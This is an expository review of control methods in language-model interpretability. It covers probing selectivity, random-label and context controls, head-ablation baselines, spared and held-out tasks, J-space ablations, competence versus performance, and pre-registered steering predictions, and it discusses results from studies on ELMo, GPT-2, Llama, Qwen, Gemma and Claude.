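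Comparing selectivity across tasks is riskier. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Learning one of three rules for each word may be easier than finding the word it depends on, so the negative selectivity doesn't show that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

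### Is memorising a problem?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need a baseline but object to this one because its labels don't depend on context. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label.

A lookup table can therefore solve the control without training a probe at all. It returns the label that a word had in the training data and gives the most frequent label for new words. If a fraction $u$ of the evaluation words are new, and the most frequent label is wrong for a fraction $e$ of those, its accuracy is

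$$1 - ue$$

With invented values of $u = 0.03$ and $e = 0.87$, that is 97.4%. Probes that are bad at this kind of memorising score higher on selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues ask why researchers should want that, since people also have to memorise a lot to learn a language.

One reply is that selectivity penalises only the probe's memorisation, which a researcher studying what the language model has learned would want to rule out.

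Pimentel and colleagues reject that distinction. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's prediction loss is an upper bound on $H(T \mid R)$, so it gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

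A model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would then reveal something about English and nothing about the model. They conclude that the field should study how easily a probe can extract information, though they don't offer a measure of this themselves.

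Hewitt and Liang similarly observe that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Their response seems more useful for claims about mechanisms. A model's later layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so it matters whether information is easy to extract. Selectivity is a crude measure of this because it accounts for only one way a probe can compute the answer itself.

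As an alternative to random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function, $c$, which strips the context from an activation. It replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, whatever sentence the word is in. The gain from context is

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors and to 0.23 bits with activations from BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT's gain over the word vectors was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. Most words have one usual part of speech, so context adds little. In a word-pair suite, the same comparison could show whether a probe detects something the model computed from the demonstrations or just the identity of the query word.

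Across 11 languages, the estimated gain was positive in five and slightly negative in six. In theory, the true gain can't be negative, because removing context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate, but they explain that even these could not fully recover the word from BERT's activations with limited data. Even the best available probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

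### Random labels on a random model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that adds no separate classifier. This method places 200 trainable vectors before the text and has GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, output a symbol for the part of speech. They tested all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all parameters randomized. Each table cell gives accuracy on the real labels, then on random ones.

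| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Randomised GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5% | 13.1 / 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.0 / 69.6% | 47.9 / 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8% | 38.8 / 35.8% |

The two controls rank the methods differently on how much they appear to learn on their own. Prompting appears to learn the most judging by selectivity on the trained model, where it scores lowest at 19.8, but the least judging by the randomised model, where it is barely above the majority baseline of 12.6%.

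Accuracy on random labels depended on the model as well as the probe. Between the trained model and the other one, it fell by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the probe with hidden units and 13 for the linear probe. A probe has to recognise a word before it can give the memorised label, and the trained model's activations evidently make that easier.

An untrained model doesn't always have this effect. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this network got 75.7% on random labels, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's own first layer. The trained word vectors probably kept the words easy to identify, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the word vectors too.

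These results contradict Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe can learn a control task. Selectivity can still be useful, because the comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on some activations being easier to memorise from than others. But a selectivity score describes the probe and the activations together. Prompting makes the two even harder to separate, because the added vectors influence GPT-2's own processing and the model may do some of the memorising.

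A researcher can combine the two controls by subtracting selectivity on the randomised model from selectivity on the trained one. The difference is 14.3 for prompting, 22.3 for the probe with hidden units and 37.7 for the linear probe. All three are positive, so by each method training helped GPT-2 more with real labels than with random ones. The order of the three is less meaningful, because real-label scores near 94% cannot rise much further.

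### Words the probe has never seen

Another way to prevent memorising is to test the probe only on words it was not trained on. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, did this with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Llama, Qwen and Gemma models chose among the answers 1, 2 and 3 with accuracy close to the 33% chance level. Datta and colleagues argue that the models often encode the correct count in earlier layers and suppress it later. This argument depends on whether their linear probes read the count from the activations or infer it in some other way.

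No word appears in both the training and test sets for these probes, so memorised counts don't help. Datta and colleagues conclude that Hewitt and Liang's random-label control doesn't apply. Given this split, the argument is sound, because accuracy on random labels for new words would be at chance by construction, and selectivity would only measure how far the probe's accuracy is above chance.

Some shortcuts still work on new words, though:

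- Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that reads word length can beat chance.
- "Distribution" and "distributions" count as different words but have the same number of i's.
- A probe that learns to recognise the ending "-ness" can predict at least two s's in words it has never seen.

Datta and colleagues also ran a single-token version in which no token appears in both sets. This prevents the probe from memorising endings that are tokens, but length and letter count could still be linked.

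A control task can detect a shortcut only if its labels depend on the feature that the probe might be using. If every prompt lists an animal, an object and a fruit in that order, a probe for word category can classify every word correctly from its position alone. Assigning random labels to words won't expose this shortcut when the test words are new, and the probe will look highly selective. A position control would instead give each of the three positions an arbitrary label, the same in every prompt, and retrain the probe on those labels.

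High accuracy on the position control would show that position is easy to read from the activations, not that the first probe used it. Shuffling the order of the categories would test this better, because position would no longer predict the answer.

### Random heads as a baseline

Random selection is also a useful control in ablation studies. If removing 50 selected heads lowers accuracy by 20 points, the researcher can't attribute the drop to the choice of heads without comparing it to the drop from removing 50 random heads.

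Yin and Steinhardt made this comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, choosing those with the highest function-vector scores, those with the highest induction scores, or heads at random. The function-vector score is Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect. The induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice. It measures how much attention a head gives, when the model reads a token for the second time, to the token that followed it the first time.

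Random heads are a fairly weak baseline, because many heads in a large model contribute little to any given task. They also come from all layers, whereas induction heads are mostly in early and middle layers and function-vector heads are slightly deeper. Damage to one layer could therefore look like damage to one mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt addressed this by also ablating random heads from specific layers.

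The same control works for adding activity to a model. Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them to models' activity on prompts with shuffled outputs. They also built vectors from random heads in the same way. If both kinds of vector had helped equally, the choice of heads would not have mattered. Vectors from the top heads brought most models close to their accuracy with correct demonstrations, though Pythia 2.8B was an exception.

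### Heads that score high on both measures

A random baseline doesn't help when two groups of heads overlap. In most of the 12 models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, although few heads were in the top 2% on both the function-vector and induction scores. Seven models had no such heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%.

Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads. A function-vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction ranks roughly between 51st and 102nd, which is outside the top 2% but inside the top 10%. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

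To separate induction heads from function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation of induction heads but skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. The table shows the general pattern in models above one billion parameters.

| Heads ablated | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Large drop |
| Induction heads | Larger drop than with random heads, approaching the first row as more heads are ablated |
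| Function-vector heads, except top induction heads | Still a large drop |
| Induction heads, except top function-vector heads | About the same as with random heads |

Induction heads appear to matter for learning from demonstrations, as earlier ablation studies had concluded, but most of their effect disappears when the ablation follows the exclusion rule. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the effect came mainly from heads with both properties. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups had similar effects.

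This is good evidence that heads specialised in induction contribute little to these tasks in larger models, but weaker evidence about induction as a process. A head that scores high on both measures might help because it carries a function vector, copies, or does both, and excluding it from the induction group doesn't show which. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training and then lose them. This may explain the correlation, but it doesn't show what a head with high scores on both measures does in the trained model.

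The scoring also gives function-vector heads some advantage in the comparison. A head gets a high function-vector score by improving answers on word-pair prompts, and the evaluation uses prompts of the same kind. The induction score depends instead on a head's attention on random tokens, whether or not this helps with any task.

### Held-out tasks

Selecting heads and measuring their effect on the same tasks would increase that advantage, because some heads would be selected only for helping with those tasks. Yin and Steinhardt therefore randomly split 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues' suite, using 26 to find function-vector heads and 11 to test the ablations. They added eight new test tasks. Four were variations on existing tasks, and four required the model to keep track of which items in a text belong together. Each of the 19 test tasks had 100 prompts with ten demonstrations.

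(Their general description of the function-vector score says that it averages over all 37 tasks, while the account of the ablations says 26. If the ablations had used the 37-task scores, only the eight new tasks would have been truly held out.)

A random split of tasks can leave close relatives on both sides, such as English-French and English-German translation, or the three-word and five-word versions of a list task. For any given pair among the 37 tasks, the probability of being separated is

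$$\frac{2 \times 26 \times 11}{37 \times 36} \approx 0.43$$

If a suite has ten such pairs, about four of them will be split between selection and testing. The test task in each split pair is nominally new but probably depends on much the same heads as its partner. A stricter split would keep whole families of tasks together. For example, a researcher could find heads on factual and translation tasks and test them on morphological and list tasks. Of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks, the four on tracking items are probably the least like the tasks they used for selection.

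### Tasks that an ablation should spare

Held-out tasks test whether an effect extends to other tasks where it should appear, while spared tasks test whether it is absent where it shouldn't. Kean and Boix-Adsera used a battery of spared tasks in their study of logic.

The main task was to judge arguments such as "If the cube is small, it is yellow. The cube is yellow. Therefore, the cube is small." The model had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid, and the correct answer here is 2. At a chosen layer, Kean and Boix-Adsera searched for the smallest subspace, meaning the smallest set of directions in the residual stream, that is enough for this task. If the columns of $U$ are those directions and $\mu$ is the average activation on neutral text, then keeping only the subspace changes an activation $h$ to

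$$\mu + UU^\top(h - \mu)$$

and ablating the subspace changes it to

$$\mu + (I - UU^\top)(h - \mu)$$

$U$ was trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to normal when only the subspace remained. The ablation used the same $U$ without further training.

A subspace of two dimensions out of 4,096 was enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one dimension out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B. Averaged over both models, ablating the subspace cut accuracy from 97–99% to chance (50–51%) on three sets of arguments, which tested new content, new sentence templates and made-up words. Keeping only the subspace left accuracy at 96–99%.

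The control battery checks whether the ablation also damaged something that every task needs, such as reading the question.

| Control task | What the model has to do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Word recall | Say which of two words was in a list of 8 or 48 | 1 or 2 |
| Sentence or nonsense | Tell an English sentence from made-up words | 1 or 2 |
| MMLU | Choose between two answers to a knowledge question | 1 or 2, or A or B |
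| Stroop | Name the ink colour described, not the colour word | 1 or 2 |
| Odd digit out | Give the digit that differs from two others | A or B |
| Raven | Complete a pattern of digits | 1 or 2 |
| PrOntoQA | Deduce a fact about invented categories | 1 or 2 |
| Multiplication | Multiply two one-digit numbers | The number |
| Continuation | Continue a Wikipedia passage | Free text |

Kean and Boix-Adsera report that the ablation had little effect on factual knowledge, word recall, cognitive control and arithmetic. When they kept only the subspace, performance on these control tasks fell to chance or below, while logic performance was preserved. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results, because if logic were more fragile than the other tasks, both interventions should have impaired it more.

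The continuation task can detect damage that the other tasks might miss. Both intact models got every word-recall item right, and a model can be badly damaged without losing accuracy on a task that easy. For continuation, Kean and Boix-Adsera measured how much the ablation changed the whole distribution of next-token probabilities, which can shift even when the top answer stays the same. The change was close to zero.

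A random subspace would have been a poor control here. Two random directions out of 4,096 usually contain so little of the activation that removing them does nothing, so almost any subspace that matters would pass the comparison. A subspace trained the same way for another task, such as recalling words, would be a more demanding control. If ablating it destroyed word recall but left performance on logic intact, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

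Spared tasks are informative only if they require the ability they are supposed to test. In the early version of PrOntoQA, checking whether a word was present gave the right answer on all 800 items. An ablation could therefore have destroyed the model's ability to deduce without changing its score, as long as the model could still find a word in the prompt, and a researcher would have wrongly concluded that deduction survived. In the corrected version, both keeping and ablating the logic subspace affected performance, which makes sense if PrOntoQA and the main task share some processing.

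### Changing the response labels

A shared response format can also confound the result. The main task and most of the controls use "1" and "2" as answers, so the subspace might encode the choice between those digits rather than logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested this by asking the same MMLU questions both with the options labelled 1 and 2 and with A and B. Before any ablation, the labels made little difference to accuracy. Qwen scored 80.5% with digits and 79.9% with letters, and Gemma scored 85.1% and 85.7%.

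The swap revealed this problem in the last layer tested in Qwen. Ablating the logic subspace there cut MMLU accuracy from about 80% to 0% when the answers were digits, but left accuracy with letters intact. At that depth, the subspace that preserves the logic task mainly produces "1" or "2". Guessing would score 50%, so the 0% score also suggests that the answer format broke down.

The results for Gemma's last tested layer were less clear. Ablation lowered accuracy with both kinds of label, though not equally. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may have a more abstract output channel that different labels share.

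In the middle layers that produced the main result, the ablation did not harm MMLU performance, even with digits as labels. The subspaces there can't be the ones the model generally uses for "1" and "2", because removing those would have harmed MMLU too. But they might still encode only the conclusion that the argument is "valid" or "invalid", after earlier layers have done the reasoning. One dimension is enough to encode two possible values, and a linear probe could decode validity at around the same depth.

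The controls don't fully rule this out. In word recall, MMLU and the Stroop task, "1" and "2" stand for whichever options the prompt lists, whereas in the logic task they always mean "valid" and "invalid". The sentence-or-nonsense task, where the digits also have fixed meanings, is the closest match in format, but the paper's text doesn't list it among the spared tasks. Swapping the labels on the logic task would help. If the same subspace also worked when 1 meant "invalid" and 2 meant "valid", it would have to carry something more abstract than the digit. Distinguishing the verdict from the reasoning that leads to it would then require interventions at earlier layers.

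### Ablating the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) apply the logic of spared tasks to a much broader claim. They studied Anthropic's Claude models and argue that a small part of a model's activity is available for reporting and flexible reasoning, while most processing happens without it.

To find that part, they measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

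$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's vectors for scoring output tokens gives one direction per token. Adding the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "lightning" at some point. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. The J-space consists of all combinations of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It usually accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

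In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to choose an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When that direction was replaced with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers ran a control to test whether other parts of the activation would work equally well. They split the model's full vector for a concept into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder with about 93%. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. A swap counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five answers.

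| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The J-space directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Without the scaling, one part might have had more effect only because it was larger. The remaining 5% might have come from later layers using the remainder to reconstruct the concept inside the J-space. A further control supports this explanation. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their normal level throughout the model, the success rate for the remainder fell to zero.

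The comparison is well designed, but it favors the J-space because the method picks directions by their average effect on output words, and the test requires an output word. Reasoning tasks that don't require the model to name the altered concept are a fairer test of the wider claim.

Gurnee and colleagues report that a model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. An experiment without ablation is consistent with this. They gave the model the same passage with one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model chose one of the right tense or word class, although the label "past" or "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When the question was about the tense or word class itself, the label did appear. The model can apparently use a grammatical property without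 representing its name in the J-space.

The ablation result may have a simpler explanation, since complex reasoning could fail first under almost any damage. A model that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time completes all four about 66% of the time if errors are independent. If damage lowers per-step accuracy to 80%, accuracy drops by 10 points on a one-step task but by 25 points, to 41%, on the four-step task. Showing that the J-space has a specific role therefore requires comparing its ablation with ablations of the same size outside it, and comparing the tasks that fail with tasks about as hard that the ablation spares.

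A model can also keep performing a task after an ablation because the ablation missed something the task requires. In its basic form, the method finds directions only for concepts that are single tokens, so "polar bear" may have none of its own. If the model can still answer questions about polar bears, the answers may not depend on the J-space, or the ablation may not have removed the concept. This problem is less likely with suites of single-token word pairs, because the method has a direction for every answer.

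## What a low score on a control task shows

When a model fails a control task, a researcher may conclude that a surface heuristic doesn't explain its success on the main task, or that the model lacks the ability the control tests. These conclusions need different premises, but a fact that undermines one conclusion often undermines the other.

### Ruling out a heuristic

Take a model that does well on antonyms. A rival explanation is that it gives whichever word most often accompanies the query, since "hot" and "cold" appear together in a lot of text. To test this, a researcher could add a control made of familiar pairs that aren't opposites:

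> bread → butter, lock → key, needle → thread, salt →

If the model fails here, the argument against the heuristic runs like this:

1. If the model solves antonyms by giving a frequent companion of the query, it does the same on familiar pairs.
2. Giving a frequent companion earns a high score on familiar pairs.
3. The model's score on familiar pairs is low.
4. Therefore, the model doesn't solve antonyms by giving a frequent companion.

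The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether its premises are true. It also helps to write down what each explanation predicts before running the control.

| How the model works | Antonyms (hot →) | Familiar pairs (salt →) |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a frequent companion | High ("cold") | High ("pepper") |
| It finds the opposite and can do nothing else | High ("cold") | Low (salt has no clear opposite) |
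| It can do either, depending on the demonstrations | High | High |

Because of the last row, a high score on the control shows very little. A capable language model would probably complete "salt" with "pepper" after three demonstrations, but this would show only that it can produce familiar pairs, not that it does so when asked for antonyms.

The claim that the heuristic earns a high score is the easiest to check, because a program that follows the heuristic can be scored on the same items. The model's score should then be compared with the program's score, not with chance. If the program gets 90% and the model gets 60%, the model is far above chance but well below what the heuristic predicts. If the pairs are so loosely associated that the program gets only 40%, a model score of 35% is no evidence against the heuristic.

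This premise can fail completely when the control is only loosely related to the heuristic. For example, a model might find the fruit in a list by looking for words spelled like the earlier answers, such as "pear" after "peach". Matching letters between words doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet, so this heuristic wouldn't help the model put words in alphabetical order. A low score on an alphabetical-order task therefore doesn't rule out that the model is relying on spelling.

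It is harder to check whether the model would use the same heuristic on both tasks. A change of template or vocabulary might be enough to stop it. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model uses the heuristic, and $M$ the hypothesis that it uses the intended mechanism. After a low score on the control,

$$P(H \mid \text{low}) = \frac{P(\text{low} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{low} \mid H)\,P(H) + P(\text{low} \mid M)\,P(M)}$$

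Suppose a model is equally likely to be using the intended mechanism or the heuristic, and that a model with the intended mechanism would score low 80% of the time. If a model using the heuristic would score low only 10% of the time, a low score reduces the probability of the heuristic from 50% to 11%. If it would score low 60% of the time, perhaps because the control's template causes errors, the probability falls only to 43%.

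### From failure to lack of ability

A researcher who concludes from a low score that the model lacks an ability is assuming that a model with the ability would have passed. That assumption holds only if the model worked out which task the researcher wanted, could read the input, and gave its answer in the expected form, and if the scoring rule accepted right answers.

If any of these went wrong, the model may have the ability after all. But the same problem can also stop a model from using a heuristic, so the failure is weaker evidence against the heuristic too. A researcher who discounts the failure when judging what the model can do can't then use it to rule out the heuristic.

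In the alphabetical tasks, for example, Llama 3.1 8B did badly on lists of five words with demonstrations, but did well after Park and colleagues trained its head weights. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model can't compare spellings, and it is poor evidence that the model ignores spelling when it does other tasks.

### Competence and performance

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. For example, someone who loses track of a very long English sentence still knows English grammar.

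Hu and Frank (2024) applied a related idea from developmental psychology in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*. An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For instance, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to understand the question, which isn't necessary if the test compares the probabilities the model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Across analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgments, Hu and Frank found that more demanding test methods gave lower scores. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so a demanding test can exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

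One objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure. If a model fails an antonym task, someone can blame the template, then the tokenizer, then the number of demonstrations, and never accept that the model doesn't know antonyms. The claim that the model is competent then isn't worth much, because no result could count against it.

Excuses for a low score can be tested, so the objection applies only to untested ones. If the template is to blame, the score should rise under a clearer one. If it doesn't, that excuse has failed, and after several such failures, lack of ability becomes the most likely explanation. The new prompt must not supply the answer, though. For example, a model given a list of every country's capital could score well on a capitals task without having known any of them.

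With enough training, a model can learn a task it couldn't do before, so success after training doesn't necessarily show that it already had the ability. It is more informative to say that a model succeeds with an instruction, or after training a thousand head weights, than to say that it "can" do the task. Llama 3.1 8B guesses when it is given ten solved lists and expected to produce alphabetical order, regardless of whether it has the ability.

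### Rival causes and how to check them

| Possible cause of the failure | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't infer the task from the demonstrations | Add an instruction | The score rises |
| Tokens hide the letters | Write the words letter by letter | The score rises on spelling tasks but not on others |
| The scoring rejects right answers | Read a sample of outputs | Some answers marked wrong are right |
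| The model lacks a fact or skill that the task needs | Test that fact or skill directly | The model fails this test too |
| The sample is too small | Calculate an interval | The interval includes scores well above chance |

It makes sense to check the last cause and the scoring first, because neither check requires a new experiment. For example, if a model gets one of ten items right on an open-ended task, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 2% to 40%, so the score is weak evidence of failure.

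Adding an instruction is often the most useful experiment. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) replaced demonstrations with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". To write the instructions, they gave Llama 3.1 405B solved examples from each task and asked it to work out the task.

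A model with 405 billion parameters wrote contradictory instructions for one of the list tasks, in which the answer is the odd word among concrete objects. One instruction asked for the word that isn't a noun, another for an adverb or adjective, and another for a verb or an action. The task's answers include "whimsical" and "read", and only the first instruction fits both. If a model that large can't settle on a rule, a smaller model's failure may be due more to the demonstrations than to a lack of ability.

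A model that succeeds with an instruction can do the task, but it may do it differently when given demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues used the method of Todd and colleagues to rank attention heads separately for demonstrations and instructions. In two Llama 3.2 3B models, the two rankings shared 7 of their top 20 heads. In two Llama 3.1 8B models, they shared only 4. Success with an instruction therefore doesn't show that the heads that matter for demonstrations contribute to the ability.

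The paper did not find a representation of the task that instructions and demonstrations share. It rightly acknowledges that this can't prove that none exists, and that other extraction methods might find one.

An instruction can also be a poor check. Function vectors from instructions worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in most base models, so a base model may fail because it can't use the instruction. Instructions may also leave the answer format unclear, which is why Davidson and colleagues dropped a few classification tasks. Keeping the demonstrations and adding an instruction avoids both problems, since the demonstrations still show the format.

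Some evidence from the models' internals supports this combination. Adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector usually helped more than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit may simply come from a stronger intervention.

Spelling words out ("w o l f, p e a r, l i o n") gives the model the letters directly, but also makes the prompt longer and stranger. Running the first-word task on the same spelled-out lists would show whether the model can still read them. Lack of direct access to letters is unlikely to be the main problem in the alphabetical tasks, because the first letter usually determines the answer and the Llama models name first letters almost perfectly.

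A model can fail a direct test, like the original task, even when it has the skill being tested. For example, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give the letter after a word's first letter, but this failure disappeared with trained head weights, so it didn't show that the model doesn't know the alphabet. A test of a component skill should therefore state plainly what the model has to do.

### Twelve tasks with predictions made in advance

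Researchers often decide what a control was supposed to show after seeing its score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) avoided this by writing down an expected score for each of 12 tasks before running any model. The study, a single-author preprint, covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with 60 to 95 word pairs per task and eight templates.

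The scores measure steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nadaf built each vector by averaging the residual stream at the last token of 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, and subtracting the average for the same inputs without demonstrations:

$$v = \bar{h}_{demos} - \bar{h}_{bare}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h'$ is the activation after steering and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. This method is simpler than the function vectors of Todd and colleagues because it uses the whole residual stream and doesn't select any heads.

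| Task | Predicted | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 |
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 |
| Capital city | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 |
| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 |
| Category (hypernym) | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 |
| Word in uppercase | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 |
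| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 |
| Word reversed | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 |
| Opposite sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 |

Nadaf counts six predictions as falsified and the other six as close, but all 12 averages were above the predicted range. The predicted order of the tasks was more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 between the middle of each range and the observed average.

The scoring explains some of the overshoot at the bottom of the table. For each template, Nadaf tried at least eight strengths at many layers and reported the best result on 50 test prompts. If a vector's true accuracy is 5%, the best of 100 independent runs would typically get 7 of 50 prompts right, or 14%. Runs at similar strengths aren't independent, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. Still, the scores for word reversal and opposite sentiment may be closer to their predictions than they look.

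It can't explain the uppercase result. Nadaf called the uppercase task "capitalize" and intended it as a negative control, predicting that steering would fail. Nadaf categorized the tasks on the assumption that work on individual characters requires a step-by-step procedure. The results vary widely between models.

| Model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
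| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.725 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.030 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.088 |

When a negative control succeeds, either the intervention has an unintended effect or the prediction that it would fail was wrong. Here the prediction was wrong, because the Llama and Gemma models could already write words in uppercase. They scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with five demonstrations, and the vector brought out some of that ability. Nadaf suggests that the models learned such operations as patterns rather than step-by-step procedures. Testing the models with a few demonstrations before the study would have revealed the ability, and would have been a much better basis for choosing a negative control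 than a theory about which tasks ought to be hard.

Mistral's low scores match the prediction, but probably not for the predicted reason. It scored 0.08 even with demonstrations, so the model had almost no ability for its vectors to bring out. One possible cause is the scoring limit of five new tokens. Mistral's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, so it may split uppercase words into more tokens and reach the limit before completing a word. This wouldn't explain failures on short words, and Nadaf didn't test it.

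The capital-city results also suggest a problem with how the study measured Mistral. With five demonstrations, the two versions of Mistral scored 0.18 and 0.10, while the other models scored 0.84 or more. Mistral probably knows more capitals than this, since it scores about 0.76 on Spanish translation. Raising the token limit and reading the outputs would be an easy way to check whether the measurement is at fault.

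The template mattered at least as much as the model. In base Llama, steering scored 0.00 on "X in uppercase is" and 0.90 on "The uppercase version of X is". If Nadaf had used only the first template, the negative control would have failed in that model, as predicted.

The first-letter task was the other falsified negative control, with scores from 0.357 to 0.777. Its scoring may be too generous. Nadaf lists substring matching for this task and mentions case-sensitive matching only for the uppercase task. Under substring matching, an output of "house" would count as the first letter of "house" because it contains an "h".

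Its baseline, however, looks too low. With five demonstrations, the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.26 and 0.38. Park and colleagues got 99.2% from Llama 3.1 8B on first letters with ten demonstrations and a different template. The extra demonstrations could explain part of the gap, but given that near-perfect result, the low scores clearly aren't due to a lack of knowledge.

Nadaf also found that steering worked best on tasks the models could already partly do without demonstrations, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 across the six models. This fits the view that a vector draws on an existing ability rather than teaching a new one. The correlations need careful interpretation because nearly all the templates name the task or strongly hint at it ("The opposite of X is"). A low score without demonstrations may mean only that the model continued the sentence in some other way.

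The clearest case is Mistral, which got 2% of antonyms right without demonstrations, 68% with five demonstrations and 74% with the vector. Excluding antonyms because of the 2% would have removed one of its best tasks. In base Llama, accuracy with demonstrations also correlates slightly more strongly with steering (0.92) than accuracy without them does (0.86). These correlations were calculated from the published scores.

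One of Nadaf's main conclusions depends on a different kind of low score. With the vector added, base Llama gave the right capital 88% of the time under one template. But when Nadaf applied the logit lens to steered runs, the capital's first token was among the ten most probable in at most 7.8% of cases at any later layer. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vector works through pathways the logit lens can't detect.

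That may be true of the middle layers, but at the final layer the logit lens is the model's own output step. If the model is about to output "Paris", that token should rank near the top. The score may be low because the capital came a few words later in the output, because the check used the wrong token (such as "Paris" without the space before it), or because the two tests used different strengths. Until someone rules these out, the low score is weak evidence about hidden pathways.

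### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a score is already so near chance that no intervention can visibly lower it. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.540 on the Raven-style pattern task, where chance is 0.500. Even if an ablation destroyed the ability, accuracy would fall by only four points, which is why Kean and Boix-Adsera declined to interpret the result.

More items would help, but it would take a lot of them. Assume that the ablated model guesses and that both versions answer the same $n$ items. They then disagree on whether an item is right about half the time. To have an 80% probability of detecting a drop of $d$ at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly

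$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.5 - d^2)}{d^2}$$

For Qwen, whose accuracy could fall by 0.04, this gives about 2,400 items. Gemma 4 12B started at 0.692 on the same task, so its accuracy could fall by 0.192, and about 100 items would be enough.

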